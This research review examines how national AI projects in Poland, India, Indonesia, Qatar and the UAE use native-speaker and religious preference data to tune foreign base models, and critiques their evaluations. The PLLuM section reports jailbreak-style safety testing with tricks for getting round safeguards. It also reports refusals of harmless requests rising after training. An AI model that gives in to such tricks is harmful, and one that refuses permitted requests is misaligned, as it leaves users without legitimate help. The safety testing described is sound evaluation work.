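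They also examined Starling, a reward model trained on GPT-4's rankings. They took 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had Starling score 181 countries as answers to each. Across the roughly 20 countries that Gallup had asked Americans about in 2017, Starling's ranking correlated at 0.93 with American opinion. Yet the language model trained on Starling's scores barely shared that ranking, and instead ranked countries much as other Mistral models did. Ryan and colleagues infer that a reward model's opinions don't carry over on subjects that its training questions leave out. For a national project, this means that a foreign reward model may do less harm than its scores suggest, and that a local one may also help less.

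More recent work suggests that tuning doesn't always pull models toward America. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, gave seven pairs of base and chat models two-country disputes and asked which side had acted more justifiably. The base version of Qwen 2.5 was neutral about China when asked in English, but the chat version favored it at odds of about 18 to 1. All three Western families moved against China, and three of the four Chinese ones moved toward it. Six of the seven families thus shifted in line with their origin, which is suggestive, but a sign test doesn't rule out chance (p = 0.125). Siding with a country in a border dispute also differs from sharing its people's views on family or faith. On views of this kind, *Whose Norms?* (2026) found no common direction. Instruction tuning made Llama, and to a small extent Qwen, more likely to put a person's own preference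 ahead of a cultural norm, but it made DeepSeek and Mistral more likely to follow the norm.

The content of the training data probably matters more than whether a model is tuned at all. In controlled experiments, *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) found that post-training amplifies imbalances of opinion in its data, much as a low β turns a 75% majority into near-unanimity. Judgments by native speakers might therefore shift a model's values in a different direction than general data would.

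### What CARE's annotators judged

The main test of whether native speakers' judgments work better is *CARE*, a dataset built by Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) at the Georgia Institute of Technology and Sony. It has 3,490 questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture in five categories, including social norms and literacy. Native annotators rated 31,700 answers from nine language models on a scale of 1 to 10, about nine answers per question. For DPO, the researchers paired the highest-rated answer to each question with the lowest-rated one. The raters were a small group, however, and may not represent their cultures.

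Pairing the two answers that differ most makes good use of expensive ratings. But the raters scored accuracy, relevance and detail, so the two answers, like those in AceGPT's pairs, will usually differ because one is wrong or lacks detail. They may still express nearly the same values, especially if the nine models were as alike in their values as the ones Zhang and colleagues tested.

Guo and colleagues used DPO to train versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Mistral. GPT-4o graded the answers to the test questions, and its grades had a correlation of 0.93 with those of native raters. In Chinese, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 3.78 to 4.88 on a ten-point scale, a large gain that still left it below the middle of the scale. Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 gained less in Chinese, and Mistral's score barely changed.

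The comparison with general preference data matters most for a project's budget. Guo and colleagues tried translated versions of OpenOrca and UltraFeedback, as well as HelpSteer3, and report that a modest number of judgments by native speakers improved cultural awareness more than larger general datasets did. UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4, was also the preference data for two of the models in which Ryan and colleagues found growing agreement with American opinion.

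The comparison changes both who judged the answers and what the questions were about, so it can't show on its own that native judges work better than machine ones. A model trained on questions about Chinese culture should do better on a test of Chinese culture, whoever rates the training answers. Isolating the effect of the judges would require keeping CARE's questions and answers, replacing the native ratings with GPT-4o's, and training again. The high correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and those of native raters suggests that the choice of judge might make little difference on questions like these.

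Guo and colleagues tested the effect of subject matter more directly by comparing training on pairs about foreign cultures with training on pairs about the native culture. The native-culture pairs scored higher in both cases, 4.87 to 4.69 in one and 3.50 to 2.98 in the other, as they should if the model is learning something specific to the culture. In the first case, though, the advantage was only 0.18 points, so pairs about foreign cultures were nearly as good.

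Translation by itself does not seem to spoil preference data either. *CroCo* (2026) trained EuroLLM-9B on general data, either in English or translated into six other European languages. With SFT, translated examples lowered scores more than English ones did. The Italian score fell by up to 7.6 points with translated examples, against 4.7 with English ones. With DPO, translated pairs did better than English pairs in at least four of the six languages. In Italian, they raised the score by 3.6 points, while English pairs lowered it slightly. The proposed explanation is that DPO learns from the difference between two answers, which remains even if translation makes both a little clumsy, whereas SFT teaches the model to copy the clumsiness. The tests were general and covered only European languages, so this does not settle how well pairs translate into Arabic or Japanese. But it makes poor translation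 a less likely reason for the general datasets' weaker results, and the choice of questions a more likely one.

### Do models with a stronger start gain more?

Guo and colleagues conclude that models benefit more from native speakers' preferences when they already handle the culture well. If so, preference data would widen the gaps between foreign base models, and a government should first choose the one that handles its culture best.

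The Chinese results only partly fit this. Qwen comes from a Chinese company and should have had an advantage, yet Llama gained more. Mistral's failure to improve does suggest that a model needs some minimum ability before preference data can help it.

Both observations fit the formula for preference training given earlier, in which the reward multiplies the odds of the better answer. Suppose that training multiplies those odds by 9, as in the earlier example with β at 0.5. A model that gives the good answer 1% of the time will then give it about 8% of the time, a gain of 7 points. One that starts at 25% will reach 75%, a gain of 50 points, and one that starts at 90% will reach 99%, a gain of 9 points. On this account, a stronger start increases the gain until the model gives the good answer about a quarter of the time, and after that the gain shrinks. This is only a plausible reading of the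 results, because scores out of ten are not shares of good answers. It suggests a simple check for anyone choosing a base model: sample several answers to each local question and see whether at least a few are good.

### A second trial in Arabic

Liang and colleagues ran an outside test of CARE. They trained Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and a version of the Emirati model Jais adapted from Llama 2 on the Arabic part of CARE, and compared the results with those from training on ArabPref, their own set of preference pairs for 22 Arab countries.

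The two datasets were made in nearly opposite ways. ArabPref draws on English-language sources: travel blogs, etiquette guides, travel advice from the American, British and Canadian governments, and an existing collection of online descriptions of cultures. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash turned this material into pairs of preferred and discouraged behavior, which were then translated into Arabic. Native speakers reviewed the test items but, judging by the published counts, not the 31,060 training pairs. The lack of review could matter a good deal for some countries, because the reviewers kept all 329 of the English test candidates for Egypt but only 32 of 144 for Somalia and 51 of 137 for Djibouti. If the training pairs are of similar quality, most of those about Somalia describe norms that a Somali would not recognize.

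The table gives results for Arabic questions after DPO. GPT-4o scored the cultural appropriateness of written answers from 1 to 5. The quiz has 992 multiple-choice questions, and their wrong options include the opposite behavior and the customs of other Arab countries.

| Test and model | Before | CARE | ArabPref | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written answers, Llama | 3.13 | 3.24 | 3.49 | 3.76 |
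| Written answers, Qwen | 3.89 | 4.21 | 4.01 | 4.27 |
| Written answers, Jais | 3.40 | 3.36 | 4.24 | 4.28 |
| Quiz, Qwen | 57.6% | 57.6% | 58.0% | 58.7% |
| Quiz, Jais | 39.4% | 45.6% | 40.2% | 43.1% |

On written answers, training on ArabPref's machine-drafted pairs worked better than training on CARE's native judgments for Llama and, by a wide margin, for Jais. The native judgments worked better for Qwen. This test favored ArabPref because the same process produced the test questions and ArabPref's training pairs, although the two covered different combinations of country and topic. On the quiz, Jais gained 6.2 points from CARE and less than one from ArabPref, while Qwen's score barely changed with either dataset.

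Jais's quiz result would be the best evidence here for native judgments. It also counts against the idea that a stronger start helps, since Jais began 18 points behind Qwen. But in their discussion of how accuracy changes with model size, Liang and colleagues report 49.2% in Arabic for the 7B Jais model, not 39.4%, perhaps because they used a different version of the model or a different setup. If 49.2% is the right starting point, training on CARE made Jais worse. On the written answers, Qwen started strongest and gained most from CARE, so this trial leaves the question about as open as Guo and colleagues' own results do.

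GPT-4o's judgments of Jais are also inconsistent. When it scored answers one at a time, it gave the version trained on both datasets an average of 4.34 in Arabic across its three criteria, and the version trained on CARE alone 3.71. When it compared the two versions' answers side by side, it chose the CARE-only version more often, by 49.6% to 42.6%. A gap of 0.63 on a five-point scale should not reverse in a side-by-side comparison. Liang and colleagues report a correlation of just over 0.60 between GPT-4o's scores and people's, well below the figure for CARE. Differences of a few tenths in the table therefore deserve little weight.

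GPT-4o's cultural scores may partly reflect qualities that have nothing to do with Arab culture. Training on CARE's Arabic questions raised the cultural score of Qwen's English answers by 0.87 points, but that of its Arabic answers by only 0.32. Llama and Jais also improved much more in English than in Arabic. Scores for general quality rose too, and for Qwen in English they rose slightly more than the cultural ones. It looks as though the models learned to give fuller, better-organized answers, which they could do most easily in their strongest language, and GPT-4o then gave those answers higher cultural scores as well. But a real gain in cultural knowledge might also show up more clearly in English, so we can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right.

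The language of the pairs made little difference. When Liang and colleagues trained each model on only the English half of ArabPref, its Arabic answers scored slightly higher than after training on only the Arabic half. For Llama and Jais, training on both halves worked best.

SFT on PALM, a set of Arabic instructions and answers curated by native speakers, raised Llama's average score in Arabic from 3.15 to 3.58, a better result than with CARE. But it lowered Qwen's score from 3.98 to 3.52 and Jais's slightly, and it reduced quiz accuracy for both models tested. Native authorship evidently does not guarantee improvement when the training method suits the model badly.

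All these effects are small compared with the effect of using a better model. A Qwen3 model with 32 billion weights scored 71.4% on the Arabic quiz without any of this training, and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus scored 76.5%, while the best of the small models scored 58.7% after training on both datasets. Since general capability raises scores this much, the quiz on Arab customs is probably mostly measuring what a model knows.

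### From customs to contested questions

CARE's results are strongest on that kind of knowledge. Native raters can tell when an answer gets a festival wrong or misses what a proverb means, and a model trained on their ratings gets better at such questions. Social norms are more complicated, because an answer may report a custom or endorse it. The two can be hard to tell apart in ArabPref, whose preferred answers on alcohol follow strict prohibition for Saudi Arabia and Libya, allow drinking in certain venues for Jordan and the United Arab Emirates, and are fairly liberal for Lebanon. Describing the custom answers a visitor who asks whether to bring wine to dinner in Riyadh, but not a Saudi who asks whether the ban is right.

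CARE shows very little about controversial topics, because Guo and colleagues left them out. That was a reasonable choice for researchers who wanted ratings that native speakers could agree on. But neither the gains nor GPT-4o's correlation of 0.93 with native raters can be assumed to hold for divorce, blasphemy or parental authority. A rater who marks down an answer about a festival has usually found a mistake, whereas two native raters may mark down opposite answers about divorce, and averaging their ratings would hide the disagreement.

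Larger collections of human choices do not necessarily capture a country's values. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) argue in *PLURAL* that PRISM, which gathered feedback from people in 75 countries, and the dataset by Zhang and colleagues mostly capture preferences about generic assistant answers and do not isolate the values behind them. PRISM also drew more than 40% of its participants from the United States or Britain. To learn a country's contested values from its own people, a project would have to write questions on which they disagree, offer answers that take different sides, and record how many people chose each answer.

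## What preference data have national model projects collected?

Poland's PLLuM (Polish Large Language Model) project trains foreign models on Polish preference judgments. The Ministry of Digital Affairs funded it, and six research institutions carried it out. *PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki et al., 2025) documents the preference stage, from hiring annotators to testing the released models. The Polish data include answers to politically disputed questions, whereas CARE's makers left out controversial topics.

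Three other projects are useful comparisons. *Pragyaan* (Rachamalla, Konakalla and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of training two models on 100,000 preference pairs that the Indian company Krutrim produced in ten Indian languages. *INDOPREF* (Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025) presents a much smaller set of judgments from native speakers of Indonesian. *Jais 2* (2026) describes an Arabic model that the Emirati university MBZUAI and the companies Inception and Cerebras trained from scratch. It serves only as a contrast because it has no foreign base model.

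| Project | Source of the prompts | Who judged the answers | Pairs | Models trained on them | What the developers tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLLuM | Mostly 33 annotators; some translated, paraphrased or converted | Project researchers and hired annotators | 57,374 | Versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral Nemo and Mixtral | General tasks, answer quality, safety |
| Pragyaan | English datasets and machine-written prompts, translated and then edited by people | Not explained in the main text | 100,000 | Llama 3 8B and Krutrim's own 12B model | Answer quality, scored by a language model |
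| IndoPref | Native speakers, partly from existing materials | Two groups of native speakers | 4,099 | None | How well AI judges match the annotators |
| Jais 2 | Public preference collections, with regenerated prompts | A language model | Over 200,000 | Jais 2 | Instruction following, general questions |

### Why the Polish models start abroad

Kocoń and colleagues trained one 7B model from random weights on their full collection of mostly Polish text. It produced grammatical Polish but invented facts and scored poorly on their tests. The collection held well over 100 billion tokens, whereas English-centered models are typically trained on trillions. The team therefore went back to further pretraining of foreign models. All 18 models they released started from Llama 3.1 (Meta), Mistral Nemo or Mixtral (both Mistral).

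Kocoń describes a "Polish hat" that developers can add to any language model (Science in Poland, *'Polish hat' for any language model was created as part of PLLuM*). The idea makes sense for preference data, because when a better foreign model comes out, the team can train it on the same preference pairs. But the pairs contain answers from 2024 models, and a newer model may make different mistakes.

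### Where the prompts and answers came from

The Polish team began by machine-translating English preference data. It had two open models, Llama 3.1 and Command R+, correct the translations, and then had people check them. The team rejected about 95% of the translated examples, mostly because their meaning had drifted or the language was unnatural. Some of the rejected data may have been usable, since DPO learned well from translated pairs in the CroCo experiments. The team also excluded datasets with answers written by ChatGPT, because of their licenses and their dependence on a commercial model.

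The team's annotators wrote most of the prompts for its own corpus by hand. They also translated and adapted prompts from English collections, including one by Anthropic, and added questions from an existing Polish dataset and machine paraphrases. The subjects include horoscopes, job applications, government services, taboo topics, stereotypes, and disputes over history, economics and international relations.

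Language models, mostly versions of Mixtral but also the Polish model Bielik, then wrote the answers. To get more variety, the team sometimes instructed them to be safe, biased, misleading, long-winded, curt or incoherent. This partly addresses the sameness that Zhang and colleagues found in models' answers, but most of these instructions vary the quality of an answer. A biased answer and a balanced one do differ in values, but an annotator comparing them isn't choosing between two positions that reasonable Poles hold.

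Annotators could also write an answer themselves if all the models' attempts were bad, and the published counts imply that they did so at least 600 times. Ranking four answers yields at most six pairs, so without these added answers the corpus's 8,757 rankings could have produced no more than 52,542 pairs, but they produced 55,067. A ranking with an added human answer can yield ten. Writing an answer is the most direct way for annotators to bring Polish views into the corpus when no model has expressed them.

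*PLLuM-Align* (Seweryn, Kołos and colleagues, 2025) presents a Polish preference dataset from the same project and describes it as made entirely by human annotators. This is a fair description of the judgments, but the annotators did not write all the answers. For questions about public administration, Kocoń and colleagues also prepared up to 5,000 pairs in which no human chose the better answer. They used an answer from a small Llama model as the rejected one.

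Krutrim relied far more heavily on machine translation. Rachamalla and colleagues drew on 57 existing datasets. A language model either translated existing English prompts and answers into the ten languages or generated new English prompts and translated those. The company's 50 in-house annotators then corrected the results and adapted them to India. They had earlier rated a small sample of the raw translations, and even the highest-scoring languages, Telugu, Hindi and Punjabi, received only about 3.6 out of 5 for grammar.

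Rachamalla and colleagues illustrate cultural adaptation with a request for breakfast ideas. A generic answer lists pancakes and cereal, while an adapted one lists idli, dosa and paratha. Such changes would make a model more useful in India, but they concern customs. The wider project has categories for disputed questions about Indian politics and religion, but its preference pairs all follow the "safe" setting. The project defines a safe prompt as neutral and non-controversial, so the pairs probably contain few questions on which Indians disagree.

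### What the annotators had to judge

The PLLuM annotators mostly ranked four answers from best to worst. They judged mainly correctness and helpfulness, and used fluency, safety, fairness, coherence and length to separate answers that were otherwise about equally good. In a second task, annotators scored single answers from 1 to 5 on all seven criteria. To turn these scores into preference pairs, the team averaged each answer's seven scores and preferred the answer with the higher average, so fluency counted as much as fairness. Different annotators scored the two answers in each of these pairs, so an answer could win because its annotator was more lenient. This had a limited effect on the data because only 4% of the pairs came from these scores.

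No criterion covers whether an answer reflects Polish values. The closest is fairness, which Kocoń and colleagues define as being neutral, inclusive and free of bias and stereotypes. If a user asks whether Poland should adopt the euro, for example, a balanced answer should score higher on fairness than one that takes a side, regardless of which side most Poles support. The annotators also received guidance based on national AI ethics guidelines and standards for non-discriminatory language, which express values set by institutions rather than drawn from a survey of Poles.

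The selection of annotators had a similar effect. About 40% were researchers and trained specialists from the project, and the rest came through a contractor after a qualification test that drew 70 applicants. Everyone then judged 100 examples that experts had already judged, and only those who agreed with the experts often enough could continue. This is good practice for facts and grammar, but on a contested question it would remove people for disagreeing with the experts.

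The corpus is a poor guide to how opinion is divided. The published counts suggest that few prompts had more than one or two rankers, far too few to estimate what share of Poles would prefer each answer. Annotators could also discard up to 40% of ranking tasks, for instance if a prompt was vague or a claim was impossible to verify. If disputed questions were harder to rank, annotators may have discarded them more often.

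IndoPref's criteria are narrower still. Native speakers wrote 522 prompts, some from scratch and some adapted from teaching materials, articles and websites. Five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, answered each one. Two groups of native annotators then scored every answer for relevance and fluency and picked a favorite. Agreement was very high (0.965 for relevance and 0.862 for fluency, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But one would expect people to agree on fluency, and the figures don't show that they would agree about family law. Wiyono and colleagues also acknowledge that their annotators were few and came from a narrow part of the population.

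Wiyono and colleagues didn't train a model on IndoPref, so their work doesn't show how training on these judgments would change a model's answers. They used the pairs to test 12 language models and reward models as judges. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked the answer that the annotators preferred 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On safety prompts, the category closest to values, the 12 judges agreed with the annotators 58% to 71% of the time. Overall agreement for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 fell from 70% to 63% when its instructions were in Indonesian instead of English. Newer models may do better, but a project that replaced these annotators with AI feedback in 2025 would have got at least a quarter of its labels wrong, judged by the annotators' choices.

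### Who ranked answers to controversial questions

In the Polish project, hired annotators handled only neutral requests, such as writing tasks and factual questions. Prompts that were controversial, toxic or designed to provoke a harmful answer went only to staff of NASK, a national research institute in the consortium, who had extra training in ethics and safety. The main reasons Kocoń and colleagues give are to spare people distressing material and to have experts with legal knowledge judge the difficult cases.

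Both reasons apply well to hate speech or instructions for self-harm, but less well to questions about economic policy or Polish history, which need not distress anyone and on which a legal expert's opinion carries no special weight. The project put political disagreement and danger in one category, so the questions on which Poles differ most went to the smallest and most uniform group of judges. The corpus contains about 10,000 controversial or sensitive examples, roughly a sixth of the total if these are pairs.

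The project's own safety test treats controversy similarly. A language model compared each answer with a reference answer, following written criteria. Under one criterion, an answer is worse for safety if it involves "controversial topics, political ideologies or sensitive issues" that may lead to conflict. A model would do well by this standard if it avoided a political question or listed the arguments blandly enough. It would earn no credit for knowing what Poles believe or for arguing as they would.

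### Training without a reference model

The team tried the algorithms DPO, KTO and ORPO, none of which needs a reward model. KTO learns from single answers labeled good or bad, so it doesn't need paired answers. ORPO gave the strongest safety results in early trials on models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, and the team chose it for the final models. A separate comparison by a group including PLLuM researcher Dawid Motyka found that PPO and DPO did better on safety, so ORPO's advantage may depend on the data or the test.

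ORPO trains the model to minimize

−log P(preferred) − λ × log sigmoid(log[odds(preferred) / odds(rejected)]),

where P is the probability of an answer, adjusted for its length, the odds are P/(1 − P), and λ sets how much the comparison counts. The first term is ordinary SFT on the preferred answer. The second makes that answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

Unlike DPO, ORPO has no reference model and therefore no β. Its formula doesn't penalize the model for moving away from its foreign starting point, although a low learning rate or a short training run can still keep it close. The first term trains the model to reproduce the whole preferred answer, and foreign models had written most of those answers. Polish annotators chose the preferred answers, but PLLuM also learned whatever phrasing and assumptions those answers contained.

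The team also compared four mixtures of data: English preference data alone, the Polish corpus alone, a version of the Polish corpus with fewer repeated answers, and a mixture of Polish and English. As the Polish corpus grew, training on it alone gave the best results. Models also trained on English pairs were competitive on safety and ordinary tasks but made more language errors, used unnatural phrases and sometimes missed the Polish context. This supports the case for native data, at least for language quality. Kocoń and colleagues report no scores for the four mixtures, only a description of the outcome, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

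### What preference training changed

The clearest effect was on safety. The team gave each model 18,656 harmful requests in Polish, some with slang, typos or tricks for getting around safeguards, and used Meta's Llama Guard to classify which answers were unsafe. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded and the share of 9,724 harmless requests that PLLuM refused before and after preference training.

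| Foreign base model | Foreign developer's chat model | PLLuM after SFT | PLLuM after preference training | Harmless requests refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.66% | 78.60% | 0.76% | 1.20%, 5.27% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 21.85% | 77.61% | 1.03% | 0.62%, 3.31% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 31.86% | 70.63% | 0.78% | 0.56%, 8.69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.27% | 70.69% | 0.79% | 0.36%, 5.22% |

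After SFT the Polish models were, unsurprisingly, much less safe than the foreign developers' own chat models, because the team had started from raw base models without the developers' safety training. Preference training then cut the attack success rate from over 70% to about 1%. Such training can evidently change a model's behavior a great deal when the preferred and rejected answers differ clearly and consistently, as refusals and harmful instructions do.

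In another test, one foreign developer's safety training carried over badly into Polish. Harmful requests succeeded against Llama's 8B chat model 0.32% of the time in English and 24.27% of the time in Polish. Mistral Nemo did slightly worse in English than in Polish. Local preference data can thus fix a real weakness, but the models here learned a standard of safety that Meta's classifier also applies. The results are little evidence of whether the models moved toward specifically Polish values.

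Preference training hardly changed the latest Mixtral-based model's general ability. Its average score across 16 Polish tasks rose by 1.75 percentage points, but nearly all of this came from one text-generation task, which improved by 26.5 points. The other 15 rose by an average of about 0.1 points, and scores on factual questions answered from memory fell by 3.4 points.

PLLuM's 8B chat model averaged 0.784 over seven criteria for answer quality, compared with 0.699 for Meta's chat version of the same Llama model. The whole difference comes from proactivity, which measures whether an answer warns of harmful consequences and suggests what to do about them. PLLuM scored 0.722 on this criterion and Llama 0.111. PLLuM's answers were also more accurate but longer, and both models scored 0.945 on safety. PLLuM also had Polish pretraining and SFT, so even the gain in proactivity may not be due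 to the preference pairs alone.

An experiment with school-leaving essays comes closer to testing culture. Four models each wrote ten essays on a task from the Polish final exam, which asks for references to literature. PLLuM's Mixtral-based chat model made 16 references to Polish culture and 9 to foreign culture. Llama 3.1 70B made 4 Polish and 12 foreign references, and GPT-4 made no Polish and 8 foreign ones. Bielik, also a Polish model, made 3 Polish and 20 foreign references, so training on Polish text is not enough to make a model favor Polish references. PLLuM's result is encouraging, but ten essays per model is a small sample, and the task tests cultural knowledge rather than values. None of the published tests put a contested question to PLLuM and compared its answer with Polish public opinion.

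### What "wins or draws" hides

Rachamalla and colleagues tested Krutrim's data by training two models, Krutrim-2-12B and Llama 3 8B, with DPO and comparing each with its earlier version. They set β at 0.3 and went through the 100,000 pairs once. A language model scored both versions' answers from 1 to 5 against reference answers from Updesh, a Microsoft dataset for Indian languages. The trained version won or drew in 60.4% of cases for Krutrim-2-12B and 61.1% for Llama 3 8B.

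If training left a model's answers unchanged, it would draw every comparison with its earlier version, giving it a combined win-or-draw rate of 100%, leaving aside cases where both answers were poor. The combined rate therefore can't show whether a model improved, and an unchanged model can even score higher than an improved one. The separate figures for wins and draws, which Rachamalla and colleagues give in an appendix, are more informative.

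| Model | Trained version wins | Draw | Earlier version wins | Both poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krutrim-2-12B | 31.7% | 28.6% | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.0% | 27.9% | 26.1% | 11.0% |

The earlier version of Krutrim's model won or drew in 58.5% of cases, almost as often as the trained version. Llama's headline figure of 61.1% is probably an addition error, because it is the sum of its wins and losses. Its wins and draws add up to 62.9%.

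Excluding draws and cases where both answers were poor, the trained version won 51% of comparisons for Krutrim's model and 57% for Llama. Rachamalla and colleagues took around 100 examples from nine categories, which could mean 100 in all or 100 from each. If there were 100 in all, chance could easily produce the trained Llama's lead of 35 to 26, but a lead of the same proportion across 900 would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The trained Krutrim model's lead is within the range of chance either way.

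The data probably helped Llama a little and had no clear effect on Krutrim's model. This difference is plausible because Krutrim had already built its own model for Indian languages, which may have had less left to learn. The judge compared answers with a reference and did not assess the values they expressed. Even a large win rate on this test would therefore be evidence of better answers in Indian languages, but only indirect evidence that Indians would endorse them.

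### Domestic weights, borrowed preferences

Jais 2 reverses the Polish arrangement. Its developers trained models with 8 and 70 billion weights from scratch, on data that included more than 600 billion tokens of Arabic. The weights were not derived from Llama, unlike those of the adapted Jais model that Liang and colleagues trained on CARE.

For the preference stage, however, the developers started from public preference collections and regenerated the prompts to improve them. Jais 2 answered each prompt, and an unnamed leading language model criticized the answer and supplied a preferred response. This produced over 200,000 pairs covering general conversation, Arabic, mathematics and instruction following. The developers then used DPO with β set to 0.1.

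This goes further than AceGPT's method, in which GPT-4 chose between two answers that the Arabic model had written. Here the judge also provided the winning answer, so DPO rewarded Jais 2 for becoming more like the judge wherever the two differed. If the judge framed a question about marriage in secular terms, the training data would mark that framing as preferred. *Jais 2* describes no role for Arab annotators in this process, although people may have labeled some of the public data it began with.

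The developers report that DPO improved instruction following in Arabic and English and raised the win rate on Vicuna's general questions, but neither result concerns values. They dealt with Arab culture mainly in SFT, with separate sets of examples on Islamic questions, poetry, food and dream interpretation.

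## How have religious sources been turned into training signals?

A religious text can influence a language model in four ways. The simplest is to include it in the training text. *MITRA* (2026) describes a version of Gemma 2 9B that was further pretrained on Buddhist texts for translation and search. Another is retrieval, in which a system looks up passages when a user asks a question and passes them to the model. *Ansari* (Kadous, Elsayed and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that searches the Quran, hadith (reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did), commentaries and an encyclopedia of Islamic law, and answers only from what it finds.

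Neither use shows a model which of two answers is better. To do that, a developer has to turn the source into either principles that a judge uses to compare answers or reference answers that a judge uses to score the model's answers.

The survey *Advances in AI Systems on Islamic Knowledge Capabilities* covers 160 studies on AI and Islam, but few projects have turned religious sources into training signals and reported what changed. The three best-documented projects all involve the Qatar Computing Research Institute.

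### Principles applied by AI judges: Fanar

The institute develops Fanar, Qatar's national model. The first generation included one model trained from scratch and another, Fanar Prime, based on Gemma 2 9B. According to *Fanar* (2025), the team trained both with DPO on about 250,000 preference pairs, balanced between Arabic and English. About four fifths of the pairs came from outside sources, mainly UltraFeedback and two other public collections. The team used religion as a filter, removing examples that conflicted with Arab cultural and religious values.

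For the remaining fifth, Fanar generated both answers, and Llama 3.1 405B and a Gemma model scored them out of ten. An answer counted as preferred if it averaged at least 8, and as rejected if it averaged between 2 and 6. For nuanced cultural issues, the team used people's choices instead. Experts also supplied example answers and preference data on controversial Islamic issues. This expert data comes closest to using religious authority as a preference label, but *Fanar* doesn't report how much of it there was or compare results with and without it.

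To check the Llama judge, the team showed users about 700 pairs of answers, and the users agreed with the judge's choices 87% of the time. But one answer in each pair was a Fanar response that a user had already disliked and Llama had already scored below 7. These were cases where people and the judge already agreed that one answer was poor, which probably inflated the figure.

The team got its best results by replacing the reference model every 40,000 pairs. The β penalty then applies only to drift since the last replacement, so the model can move further from Gemma than it could with a single fixed reference.

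*Fanar 2.0* (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor based on Gemma 3 27B and trained with DPO on 280,000 pairs. To choose cultural topics, the team grouped user-flagged answers by theme. For each theme, language models wrote one answer that fit local values and one that violated them. The team deliberately used models without safety training to write the violating answers. The two answers in each of these pairs should therefore differ widely in values, unlike those in most CARE or AceGPT pairs.

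A panel of five open models from Google, Alibaba, Cohere and Meta then scored the answers for quality, value alignment and cultural appropriateness. So Qatari developers set the principles but relied on foreign models to apply them to each answer. The team's own tests give some reason to doubt this kind of scoring. On 1,448 answers that people had rated for cultural alignment, two of the panel's models, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B, had agreement scores (where 1 is perfect) of 0.52 and 0.47, compared with 0.64 for human annotators.

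FanarGuard, a small model that the team trained to score answers for safety and cultural fit, reached 0.54. It could in principle serve as a reward model, but Fanar uses it to check requests and answers after training. In one of its examples, an answer calls sex before marriage a personal choice that is entirely acceptable if both people consent. The answer is labeled safe but culturally misaligned.

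On the team's own test of Arabic cultural alignment, Fanar 2.0 scored 4.32, compared with 3.34 for Google's chat version of the same Gemma model. On a multiple-choice test of Islamic culture, the gap was much smaller, 85.38 to 83.35. One would expect this pattern if training mainly changed how the model frames its answers. But the scores provide little evidence about the effect of the preference pairs alone, because the team also used its cultural test to guide development, and Fanar 2.0 had further pretraining and SFT as well as DPO. The released model is also an average of three sets of weights, with 40% coming from an SFT version.

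### Scholars as judges

Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026), in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, ran a more informative experiment, with seven specialists in Islamic thought, law and ethics as judges. The senior scholars among them wrote the principles for a good answer. It should reason from Islamic concepts instead of adding a verse to a secular argument, and should question a prompt's assumptions about matters such as rights or autonomy. Where scholars disagree, it should say which views have consensus, majority or minority support.

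Over about a year, the specialists wrote questions and compared answers from three models. They kept a question only if at least one answer was unacceptable, and wrote, edited or approved a better one. This produced 2,782 SFT examples. Pairing acceptable answers with unacceptable ones also produced 5,386 preference pairs, and in 91% of them the preferred answer was a specialist's.

The researchers added this material to the training data for a Gemma 3 4B model that had been further pretrained on Arabic and English. It made up about 0.1% of the SFT examples and under 3% of the preference pairs. Three senior scholars then compared versions of the model on 150 new questions, without knowing which version had written which answer.

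The scholars preferred the version with the new SFT examples in 51.3% of judgments and the version without them in 14.4%. The rest were ties or cases where both answers failed. Adding the preference pairs as well made much less difference. The scholars preferred the version with the pairs 28.0% of the time and the SFT-only version 20.9%, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.166).

This fits the finding in *Value Drifts* that SFT generally sets a model's stances, but it doesn't show that religious preference pairs are useless. Most of the preferred answers had probably already appeared in the SFT data, so the model had little left to learn from the pairs. Sencar and colleagues also didn't train a version on the pairs without the new SFT examples, which would have shown the effect of the pairs alone.

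The scholars found the last comparison hard to judge. Their agreement was 0.036, where 0 is chance, and 0.142 across all comparisons. But all three favored the versions with new data over the original. They had also written the principles and the test questions, so the result shows that the model moved toward their framework, but not that other scholars would approve of it. Sencar and colleagues say they did not set out to represent the opinions of Muslim populations.

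### Rewards based on reference answers

Bhatia, Mubarak and colleagues (2026) tried to derive a training reward from scripture in *From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering*. They used canonical texts to build 5,000 training examples in Arabic and English, each with a reference answer. In one example, the question is what will happen to a barrier described in the Quran when God's promise comes, and the reference answer is that He will level it.

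They first trained three models with SFT on 25,000 examples, then used GSPO, a method related to GRPO, with Qwen3-235B scoring the answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on a separate test of 3,810 questions, averaged over Arabic and English. Each column adds a step to the one before.

| Model | Before | SFT | Reward training | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B (Saudi) | 37.75 | 38.30 | 39.55 | 40.76 |
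| Fanar-1-9B | 35.40 | 36.45 | 38.18 | 41.20 |
| Qwen3-4B | 21.85 | 30.55 | 30.83 | 38.85 |

Reward training added between 0.3 and 1.7 points. Differences this small may be noise, because Fanar 2.0, which the researchers tested but did not train, scored 48.20 in Arabic in one table and 50.40 in another. Retrieving Quranic verses helped two of the three models more than reward training did. When Qwen could search repeatedly before answering, its score rose to 48.90.

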